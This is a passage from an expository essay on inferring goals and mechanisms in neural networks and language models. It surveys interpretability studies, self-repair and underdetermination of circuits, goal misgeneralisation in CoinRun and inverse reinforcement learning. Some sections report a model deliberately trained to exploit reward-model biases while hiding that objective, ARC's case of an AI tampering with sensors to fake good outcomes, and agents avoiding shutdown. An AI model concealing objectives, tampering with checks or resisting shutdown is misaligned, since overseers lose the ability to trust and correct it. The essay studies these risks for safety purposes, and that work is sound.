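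### Planned rhymes

The way a language model writes verse provides better evidence of use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. They built a substitute for parts of the model from 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many match recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they could graph which features had influenced which. Since the graph describes the substitute, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the features' activity in the original model.

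One prompt contained the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. The model therefore didn't wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme, though it could have produced the same line that way. The "rabbit" and "habit" features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. For example, the "rabbit" features made the model more likely to write "like", which set up a comparison with a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

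In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. It usually changed the rest of the line to fit that word. For instance, a line about the moonlit night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the couplet about the carrot, the same kind of edit had an effect only at the line break.

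This is a small case of what James described in Romeo, where the end is fixed and the path varies. Here, however, the end is a particular word. "Green" does not rhyme with "light", the last word of the poem's first line, and the model did not restore the rhyme. So the experiment is good evidence that the model planned the last word, but poor evidence that it had a persistent aim to rhyme.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other poems, they could not tell whether the model had no plan or had one that their features did not capture. Their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are ones where the method succeeded.

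### How many models plan

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a strict definition of planning, which requires a single representation to help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this definition in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" rather than "a" before that word. In couplets, models often settle on a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom prepare for it far ahead.

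Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how widespread planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering altered the planned rhymes, and the words leading up to them, across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three model families they examined, more clearly in the larger models. But patching the activations showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on this information. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line, and from around layer 30 it depended on the line break.

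The methods may explain the difference. Steering adds a signal that might not normally be present, so it shows that a model would respond to a plan in that place. Patching replaces one natural state with another, which is a better test of what the model normally relies on. A model could easily respond to steering in a place where patching has no effect.

### Swapping a strategy

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way of finding and changing unspoken concepts in several of Anthropic's models. For each layer, they calculated

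J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

over 1,000 prompts, including the effect on later tokens as well as the present one. Combining J with the model's output stage gives a direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. Roughly, it is the direction in which a small push would do most to make the model produce that token now or later, averaged over many contexts. Researchers can read off which directions are strong at any point. They can also measure the strengths of two of them, exchange the two values, and leave the rest of the activations alone.

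In a couplet about a soldier marching "into the night", the method revealed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model ended the line with "coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the plan affected the wording that led up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In a factual example, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the unstated step produced the intended answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

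Another experiment came closer to finding an aim. The prompt listed a series of choices between A and B, ending with A, and stated that the latest result had made the model either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. Directions for words like "repeat" were strong after a happy result, and the model chose A, while "switch" was strong after a sad one, and it chose B. Swapping these directions reversed the choice in both cases. Chalmers's log would need entries of this kind, since "repeat" here works as an intention, not just a topic. But the swap changed only the means, not whether the model preferred happy results to sad ones.

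The method also showed that a representation can cause one behaviour and be irrelevant to another. While the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" in its activations with that of "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The representation of "Spanish" was readable in both cases. Similarly, changing a goal representation might alter what a model reports about its aims, or how it reasons about them, without altering its routine behaviour.

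In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" became readable in its activations. Removing these representations undid most of the improvement. This is fairly direct evidence that a represented standard can guide behaviour, although a list of active words does not show the model's attitude to them. The method is also limited to concepts that a single token can express, which excludes most goals.

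### A model with a hidden objective

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores the language model's answers. Reward models can have biases, such as preferring answers with some irrelevant feature. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit such biases and keep quiet about it. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found a list of biases. They then trained it to exploit some of the listed biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and penalised it for mentioning them.

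They left other biases on the list out of this second stage. According to the documents, reward models also gave higher ratings to poems that ended with an extra verse about the poem itself, and to answers on legal topics that told the user to call 911. Nobody rewarded the model for either behaviour, but it did both more often as training went on. It also exploited new biases when a prompt described them. Separate habits would not have spread in this way. A general aim of getting high ratings from reward models, together with beliefs about what earns them, predicts all of these behaviours. This explanation also fits the principle that a system wants what its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true.

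Marks and colleagues then gave the model to four teams without telling them its objective or how it was trained. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. Their successful methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it failed. The result is encouraging for audits with full access, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability and how much from the training data, which contained documents describing the biases.

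Lindsey and colleagues already knew the objective when they looked for the mechanism behind it. They found a feature that responded to text about the Oxford study and its list of biases. It was also active in all 100 short conversations they tried with the assistant, whatever the subject. When they presented the same questions without the conversation format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. Five other features related to the biases showed a similar contrast. Suppressing these features made the behaviours much rarer. The figures are percentages, and the two from the legal answer come from 50 samples each.

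| Behaviour | Rewarded in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra verse about the poem | No | 48 | 12 |
| Advice to call 911 | No | 42 | 6 |
| Advice to vote, in the same legal answer | Yes | 56 | 0 |

By contrast, when the model answered "chocolate" to a question about the best ingredient for a soup, the features for the biases contributed only weakly. Most of the influence came directly from features for recipes and herbs, so training had apparently also produced a simple habit of recommending chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". An observer who saw only the model's recipes could not tell how much of the preference for chocolate came from habit and how much from the wider objective.

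The bias features come closer to a goal than anything the probes found in GPT-OSS-20B, because suppressing them changes several behaviours that serve the same end. On their own, they seem to represent the biases as a topic, since the main one also responds to documents about the study. Gurnee and colleagues could likewise read "reward" and "bias" in the activations of a model trained to appease reward models, but either word could be part of a belief as easily as an aim. The features are goal-like because, in conversation, they push the model towards whichever bias suits the request. Lindsey and colleagues traced that effect in three kinds of answer. They weakened the objective's influence but did not replace the objective with a different one, whereas an engineer does replace the maze program's objective by moving the zero on its map.

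## Whether mechanistic explanation survives when a network can do the same thing in several ways

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for their model's hidden objective, some of the unwanted behaviour remained. The suppression may have been incomplete, or another part of the model may have produced the behaviour without those features. Anyone who hopes to control a model through its mechanisms needs to know how often it has such alternatives.

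The explanation of the Sokoban network covers every level of the puzzle, but it doesn't cover a network that solves Sokoban by another method. A critic can therefore revive the modest version by pointing to differences between mechanisms instead of differences between runs. In AI safety, the argument goes like this:

1. Researchers find structures inside present-day models, such as a pattern of activations that goes with deception, and developers hope to monitor or change behaviour through them.
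2. This works only if the structures stay similar enough for the same tools to keep finding them, and if the structures reliably predict behaviour.
3. Networks can produce the same behaviour through many different structures.
4. A change in an AI system can therefore remove a structure and leave the behaviour.
5. So a safety claim based on the structure can fail without warning, while a description of the behaviour or the goal still applies.

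If a developer connects a model to software that lets it write notes to itself, part of the model's goal may end up in the notes, where even a good probe of the model can't detect it. New designs cause similar problems. Researchers had to adapt their transformer tools before they could use them on Mamba, which has no explicit attention, even though Mamba's calculations are mathematically equivalent to a form of attention. There is also evidence that a monitored model can keep a behaviour while its internal form changes.

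Hendrycks and Hiscott reach a similar conclusion in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They think AI researchers should start with large-scale patterns of activity across many neurons, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing molecules. They point out that removing whole layers often changes a model's behaviour very little. They also doubt that anyone can compress terabytes of parameters into an explanation that a person could grasp without leaving out the rare cases, where the risks often are.

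The point about rare cases is good. A short explanation can cover many cases if a network reuses the same parts, as the Sokoban network does with its kernels, but nobody knows how much of a large language model is like that. The verdict that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh, since Taufeeque and colleagues used their explanation to work out which weights to change to make the Sokoban network solve larger puzzles. Whether the point about removed layers holds depends on why the behaviour survives.

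### Direct and total effects

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream. The model uses the final total to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's activations separately.

Since the parts' outputs add up, a researcher can work out how much each part contributes to the logit of the right answer. In the made-up example below, attention layer A contributes 2.0. The middle column shows the result of removing A's contribution while holding everything else fixed, and the last column shows the result of removing it and letting the later layers recalculate.

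| | Normal run | A removed, rest fixed | A removed, rest recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Later MLP C | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Logit | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Removing A directly causes a fall of 2.0, but the total fall is 0.6 because the later layers restore 1.4, or 70 per cent of the direct effect.

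This is about what McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found in the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. To ablate an attention layer, they replaced its output with its outputs from other prompts. In one example they ablated layer 18, and the contribution of layer 20 grew while those of the other later attention layers barely changed. They named the effect after the monster that grew new heads. (Early layers behaved differently. They had almost no direct effect on the answer but a large total effect, because later layers depended on them.)

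Layer 20 resembles the left foot of Pflüger and Lewes's frog, which takes over when the right foot is gone. But part of the compensation comes from MLPs that normally cancel some of what earlier layers contribute, as C does in the table. When the earlier contribution disappears, there is less to cancel. If an MLP always subtracts 70 per cent of A's output, the model loses only the remaining 30 per cent when A is removed, even though nothing has taken over A's function. At layer 23, almost all of the compensation was of this kind.

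### What does the compensating

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads while several models processed ordinary text. They found compensation in every model, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the right answer got a higher logit after the ablation than before.

They traced part of it to a step that most researchers treat as a technicality. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final total by a number proportional to its overall size. A head that contributes strongly to the right answer usually agrees with the rest of the total, so removing it makes the total smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that is left. If S is the number before the ablation and S′ the number after it,

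change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51. It therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even if every later component does what it did before. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step offsets roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn against taking the figure as precise.

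Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that normally cancel the head's output. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in a layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. Which neurons do this depends on the text. In a smaller model, no neuron ranked among the ten largest compensators for one particular head in more than 16 per cent of cases.

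Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model, but came to suspect that much of it is a by-product. They also discuss the possibility that the running total is a provisional guess at the next token and each layer reduces the remaining error. This would be control by error in Rosenblueth and colleagues' sense, and it predicts that a later head will do a job that an earlier one has left undone. Some heads seem to work this way, but others, including those that track the previous token, do not seem to get repaired.

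Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found related behaviour in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network partly reversed what the previous layer had just added. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. The corrections were absent early in training, so the transformer architecture alone does not produce them. They can't account for all compensation, because Rushing and Nanda also found compensation in GPT-2, which lacks these corrections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a theoretical result that training on hierarchically structured data tends to spread the ability to predict over several components, so some can make up for the loss of others. This may help explain the compensation that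 the corrections don't.

Compensation is therefore itself a mechanism that researchers can study. For example, they can hold the division step fixed during an ablation and see how much of the repair disappears. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the organisation of components matters more than the components in isolation, because behaviour survives ablation. That is probably right, but a mechanistic explanation also describes how components are organised.

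Compensation undermines the usual guess that a part did not matter if the behaviour survives without it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who looks for the smallest working part of the system will find two equally good answers, A alone and B alone. Both are wrong about the whole system, because when the input is 0, setting A to 1 makes the output 1, and so does setting B to 1. Only an explanation that includes both components predicts the results of both experiments.

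### The clock and the pizza

Different networks can also learn different methods for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to do addition that wraps round at 59, as hours wrap round at 12. All the networks they describe in detail start by placing the numbers at equal intervals around circles.

Some networks then add the angles, much as a person works out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. Other networks use what the researchers call the pizza algorithm, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies between the centre and 2, and the point halfway between 7 and 9 lies between the centre and 8, on the opposite side. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and the halfway point of every other pair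 that adds up to 4 is also on the line through 2 and 8. Each line through the centre corresponds to one answer, so the network only has to work out which line the point is on.

This method cannot distinguish between the sums of pairs that lie opposite each other on the circle, because the halfway point of every such pair is the centre. For example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have the same halfway point. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks get round this by using several circles that order the numbers differently, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When the researchers left a pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 per cent.

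The two algorithms give each possible answer *c* these logits, for a circle with spacing *w*:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre, which makes the pizza network less confident when *a* and *b* are far apart on the circle. With only one circle left in place, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in one network's logits, and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

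Small changes in a network's design or starting parameters can determine which algorithm it learns, and a single network may contain several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm. This is clear evidence of multiple realisability, which Rajcic and Søgaard blamed when their probes failed to identify tasks from raw weights. Zhong and colleagues could still tell the mechanisms apart. Two networks that give the same answers can differ in the confidence they assign to those answers, so whether they "do the same thing" depends partly on how closely we compare their outputs.

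Networks with the same design and task can use different mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks that track, without error, whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. Ten of them need only two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen need three, and one needs four.

### Many explanations of one network

Méloux and colleagues asked instead whether the usual tests would pick out only one explanation of a single network. If more than one explanation passes, the problem is underdetermination.

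In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. For example, a network can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

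The network was small enough for the researchers to test every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions as the algorithms' steps should. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

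The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

The total of 45,500 makes the problem look bigger than it is. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so there is little to test an explanation against. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units of the network. The circuit test checks only whether a part can do the job by itself, so both A and B would pass it in the example with two copies. The 159 results are harder to dismiss because they passed tests that intervened on the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and to give a causal reason for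 whatever it leaves out.

Nobody can test every circuit in a real language model, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour almost equally well. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset within groups of neurons from three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer, but less so when it was confident. Two standard ablation methods also gave completely different results for the same neurons.

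*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. This is a problem for anyone who has already presented one of them as the explanation, but it also means that further experiments could help decide between them. Underdetermination is much more serious when no possible experiment would separate the candidates.

### When two networks have the same explanation

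If networks vary this much, it would help to know when an explanation of one also applies to another. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test for equivalence doesn't require stating either explanation.

The method first makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour. It then tests whether each variant's activations are more similar to those of its original or of the other network. If the two networks work in the same way, a variant should be closer to its original only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variants are always closer to their originals, the score is 0.

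Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers from each. Pairs that shared a program scored high. The sorting programs averaged 0.43 when compared with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting programs.

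They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences in which John gives Mary something and the model has to supply "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion, at least for this task.

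Making the variants requires already knowing which parts don't contribute, and Méloux and colleagues' results show that the usual tests may not settle this. The method can still be useful if different reasonable choices of circuit lead to similar scores.

### Explaining at the level where mechanisms agree

A mechanistic explanation does not have to include every detail in which two networks differ. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a precise account of how it can leave details out. They start with a detailed causal model *L*, such as a network, and a simpler one *H*, such as an algorithm. A translation τ turns states of *L* into states of *H*, and ω does the same for interventions. *H* is an abstraction of *L* if, for every intervention *i* that the translation covers,

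τ(result of L after i) = result of H after ω(i)

In other words, an experiment on the network must have the result that the corresponding experiment on the algorithm predicts.

One of their examples is a small network with four inputs. The algorithm checks whether the first two inputs are equal, then whether the last two are, and then whether these two checks gave the same result. Two units in the first hidden layer have equal activations exactly when the first two inputs match. With inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second matches, so the answer is no. If a researcher replaces those two units' activations with the ones from a run where the first pair matched, the algorithm predicts that the answer will change to yes, and it does. The algorithm has no counterpart for the four units of the next layer, but it still correctly predicts the results of such experiments.

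Two networks with different details can share an abstraction. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza networks share one. The common algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each neuron in the networks is active for a set of possible answers, and the spacing between those answers varies across neurons. The right answer gets the most support because it belongs to all the sets. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) supports the idea that the variants are closely related, by showing that the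 pizza's pattern of activations is a flattened version of a more general one. Both studies are mostly about modular addition, and most tasks may not have such a neat common algorithm.

A goal can also be part of an abstraction. For the maze program, *H* could consist of a target and the rule "take a shortest route to the target". Moving the zero on the map has the effect that *H* predicts for a change of target. The same *H* would fit a program that stored its target as a pair of coordinates and searched in some other way. *H* therefore gives a causal explanation of what the two programs have in common, which defenders of the modest version say only a teleological explanation can express. This causal explanation also requires more than Jackson and Pettit's program explanation, because some state inside the system has to correspond to the target. The maze-solving network only partly meets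 this requirement, since swapping its cheese channels redirected the agent in only some mazes.

Abstraction has drawbacks. If the translation rules are too loose, almost any system counts as running almost any algorithm, which is close to the problem that Méloux and colleagues ran into. Geiger and colleagues think that which translations to allow is best considered together with how well an explanation predicts and generalises. Abstraction also loses information. For example, knowing the algorithm that the clock and the pizza share doesn't tell us on which sums a pizza network has the lowest confidence.

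### The same result for the wrong reason

A description that fits several mechanisms sometimes leaves out the information that matters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on theoretical problems in AI safety, discusses such a case in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* Suppose an AI system chooses actions by predicting what cameras and other sensors will record, and its developers want the sensors to show happy people. The system could achieve this by making people happy or by tampering with the sensors. The sensors would record the same thing either way, so "it acts so that the sensors show happy people" is true of both.

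ARC hopes to detect tampering by its mechanism, because tampering would lead to the prediction of a good recording in a different way. ARC uses the Fermat test for prime numbers to show how this could fail. The test picks a random number *a* smaller than *n* and checks whether *a* to the power *n* leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every *a*, because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16. Composite numbers that do this are called Carmichael numbers. If someone defined "prime" as passing the Fermat test and searched for a number with some further property that is rare among primes, the search might well return a Carmichael number.

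Mathematicians have better tests that tell the two apart, and ARC knows of no case in which nobody can distinguish the mechanisms. But a network that had learned something like the Fermat test might not also contain a better test, and even if it did, there might be no way to find it automatically. ARC's post gives a chance of about 20 per cent that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out tampering. If they are not, interpretability can't solve the problem either, because no practical procedure would reveal which mechanism produced a prediction.

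ARC's example counts against the last step of the safety argument, which recommends describing the behaviour or the goal because that description still applies when the mechanism changes. If a description applies equally to honest success and to tampering, it cannot help detect tampering. Studying large-scale patterns of activity, as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, could help if those patterns differ between the two cases, but that would also be a way of distinguishing mechanisms.

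### What the safety argument gets right

The argument is right that nobody should assume internal structure will stay the same. Safety researchers can avoid this assumption by repeating their tests whenever a developer retrains a model, changes its design or connects it to new software. This may take a lot of work, because an explanation of one design may not apply to another, and methods for checking whether it does, such as Sun and Toneva's, are still at an early stage.

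A structure can also be a poor guide to behaviour, even in a model that has not changed. If a monitor finds that a known mechanism for deception is inactive, this is evidence that the model is not using that mechanism to deceive anyone. To conclude that the model is not deceiving anyone at all, researchers would also need evidence that it has no other way to do so. Self-repair makes that evidence harder to get, because an alternative mechanism may have little visible effect until someone suppresses the known one.

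## When the same behaviour fits several goals

In ARC's example, the readings would show happy people whether or not the AI system had tampered with the sensors. Goals can be just as hard to tell apart. An agent may reach the same place from every starting point and get round every obstacle, while two quite different descriptions of its goal fit everything it does.

### The coin and the end of the level

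CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on levels that a program kept generating, so it had to cope with unfamiliar layouts. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

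They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Measuring how goal-directed the agent is would not reveal the problem, because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal scores as high as one that pursues the right goal.

Bayes' rule shows why nobody could have found the agent's goal from its success in training. Suppose an observer is comparing "it wants the coin" with "it wants to reach the end", and each hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9 to the move that serves its own goal. After each episode,

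new odds = old odds × P(move | wants coin) / P(move | wants end)

While the coin is at the end, both hypotheses predict the same move, so the ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and even a thousand such episodes leave the odds unchanged. If the coin is to the left and the end is to the right, a move to the right has a probability of 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under the second. That move multiplies the odds in favour of the end by 9, and a second such episode brings the total factor to 81.

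New layouts and new monsters don't help distinguish the two goals, because they test whether the agent can reach the place where both goals are. Plasticity and persistence are therefore evidence that the agent has some goal, but they can't show which one unless the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour in the situations tested.

The conflict also has to be real. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it almost as often, in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often on the way. If an agent that wanted the coin would get it 90 per cent of the time, getting it once would shift the odds towards "wants the coin" by a factor of only 0.9/0.555, or about 1.6, while missing it once would shift them the other way by a factor of 0.445/0.1, or about 4.5.

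### Right, or as far as the wall

"Reach the end" is also ambiguous, because the agent's goal could be to touch the wall or just to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these goals by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going.

The network was trained with two components: an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. A researcher who inferred the network's goal from the critic would have been right that the coin didn't matter but wrong about where the agent would go. To infer a system's goal from its internals, researchers have to find the part that controls its behaviour.

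Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn a substitute for the intended goal when the substitute is simpler or gives more frequent feedback. But it isn't always obvious which candidate is simpler. In another maze experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned more about colour than about shape, although the training reward did not favour either.

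The remedy is to separate the goals during training. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also handle coins elsewhere. But small changes are not always enough. In Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent kept using the corner as a guide unless the cheese's position had varied over quite a large area during training.

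### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. This problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, never has a unique solution. A reward of 0 for every outcome fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

The goals of agents that make mistakes are even harder to infer, because the observer has to work out both what they want and how well they pursue it. An agent that always takes the best action for a reward R behaves exactly like one that always takes the worst action for −R. For example, "it likes coins and plays well" and "it hates coins and plays as badly as possible" predict the same behaviour wherever the coin is. The two explanations are also about equally simple, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer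 either, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues.

For a machine, this may be only a choice of notation. The maze program moves towards the lowest number on its map, but a programmer could put a minus sign in front of every number and have it move towards the highest, with the same behaviour. The ambiguity matters more when an agent makes mistakes. Someone who returns to a slot machine every day may want to gamble, or may want to stop but keep failing. An observer can't tell which is true without evidence or an assumption about the person's self-control.

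In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh consider the simpler case of an agent that makes no mistakes. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity is between rewards that always lead to the same behaviour, such as a reward and its double. Experimental ambiguity is between rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some environments, but not in any that have been observed. The first kind is unavoidable, though they regard it as in some ways superficial. They prove that a researcher who can choose the agent's environments can eliminate the second kind, in some cases with only a few environments.

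A simplified example shows why choosing the environment is so powerful. Suppose getting the coin is worth 1 to an agent and getting nothing is worth 0, and a researcher wants to know what reaching the end without the coin is worth. The researcher offers a choice between a sure way to the end and a gamble that gives the coin with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. If the agent switches to the gamble when *p* passes 0.3, reaching the end is worth 0.3 to it. Each choice can halve the remaining range, so ten choices determine the value to within a thousandth. (Richens and Everitt's umbrella example works the other way round, by assuming the values and inferring the probabilities.)

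Amin and Singh's proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in a Markov decision process, where the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. Optimal behaviour is a strong assumption. An agent that answers each of the ten questions correctly with probability 0.9 has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong, and an early mistake confines the rest of the search to the wrong range. Repeating the questions would correct random mistakes but not consistent ones. It may also be impossible to put such choices to a trained network, since the CoinRun agent has never learned to interpret a gamble.

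*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that most methods for inferring rewards use data from one fixed environment. The ambiguity about which goal explains a person's behaviour then remains even if the person tries to show the learner what they want.

Knowing an agent's goal isn't always enough to predict its behaviour. Two CoinRun agents might both want the coin, but only one might believe that a new kind of monster is dangerous. They would behave the same way until they met one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how far an observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour and use them to predict what it will do in new environments. They assume that a world model guides the agent and derive bounds on its behaviour in those environments, which they describe as a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural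 data alone. Evidence from inside the agent could in principle allow better predictions, for example by revealing what it believes about the monster before it meets one.

### Different ends, the same steps

Agents with different goals can also behave the same way for a time, which is the converse of equifinality. Someone who saves money may be planning to buy a house, start a business or leave the country, and the saving looks much the same in each case. A more specific action, such as buying a one-way ticket to Oslo, is better evidence of the person's goal because fewer plans require it.

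Langosco and colleagues built a game in which two different goals could produce the same behaviour. The agent collected keys and used each one to open a chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent with the goal of opening chests and one with the goal of collecting keys would both pick up every key they could. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to pursue keys, an intermediate step towards opening chests, even when it had more than it could use.

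The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is a general claim of this kind. It holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Self-preservation is the standard example, because an agent that is switched off can do little to achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that more argument is needed to conclude that agents are likely to avoid shutdown. An agent may have several final goals, and one of them, such as respect for what people want, may conflict with self-preservation.

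Thorstad's point also affects what an observer can learn about an agent's goal. Suppose two possible goals would each lead an agent to avoid shutdown with probability 0.9, and a third would do so with probability 0.1. Seeing the agent avoid shutdown cuts the odds of the third goal relative to each of the others by a factor of nine, but leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. An intermediate step can therefore count against some goals without showing which of the others the agent has.

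### Models that avoid being shut down

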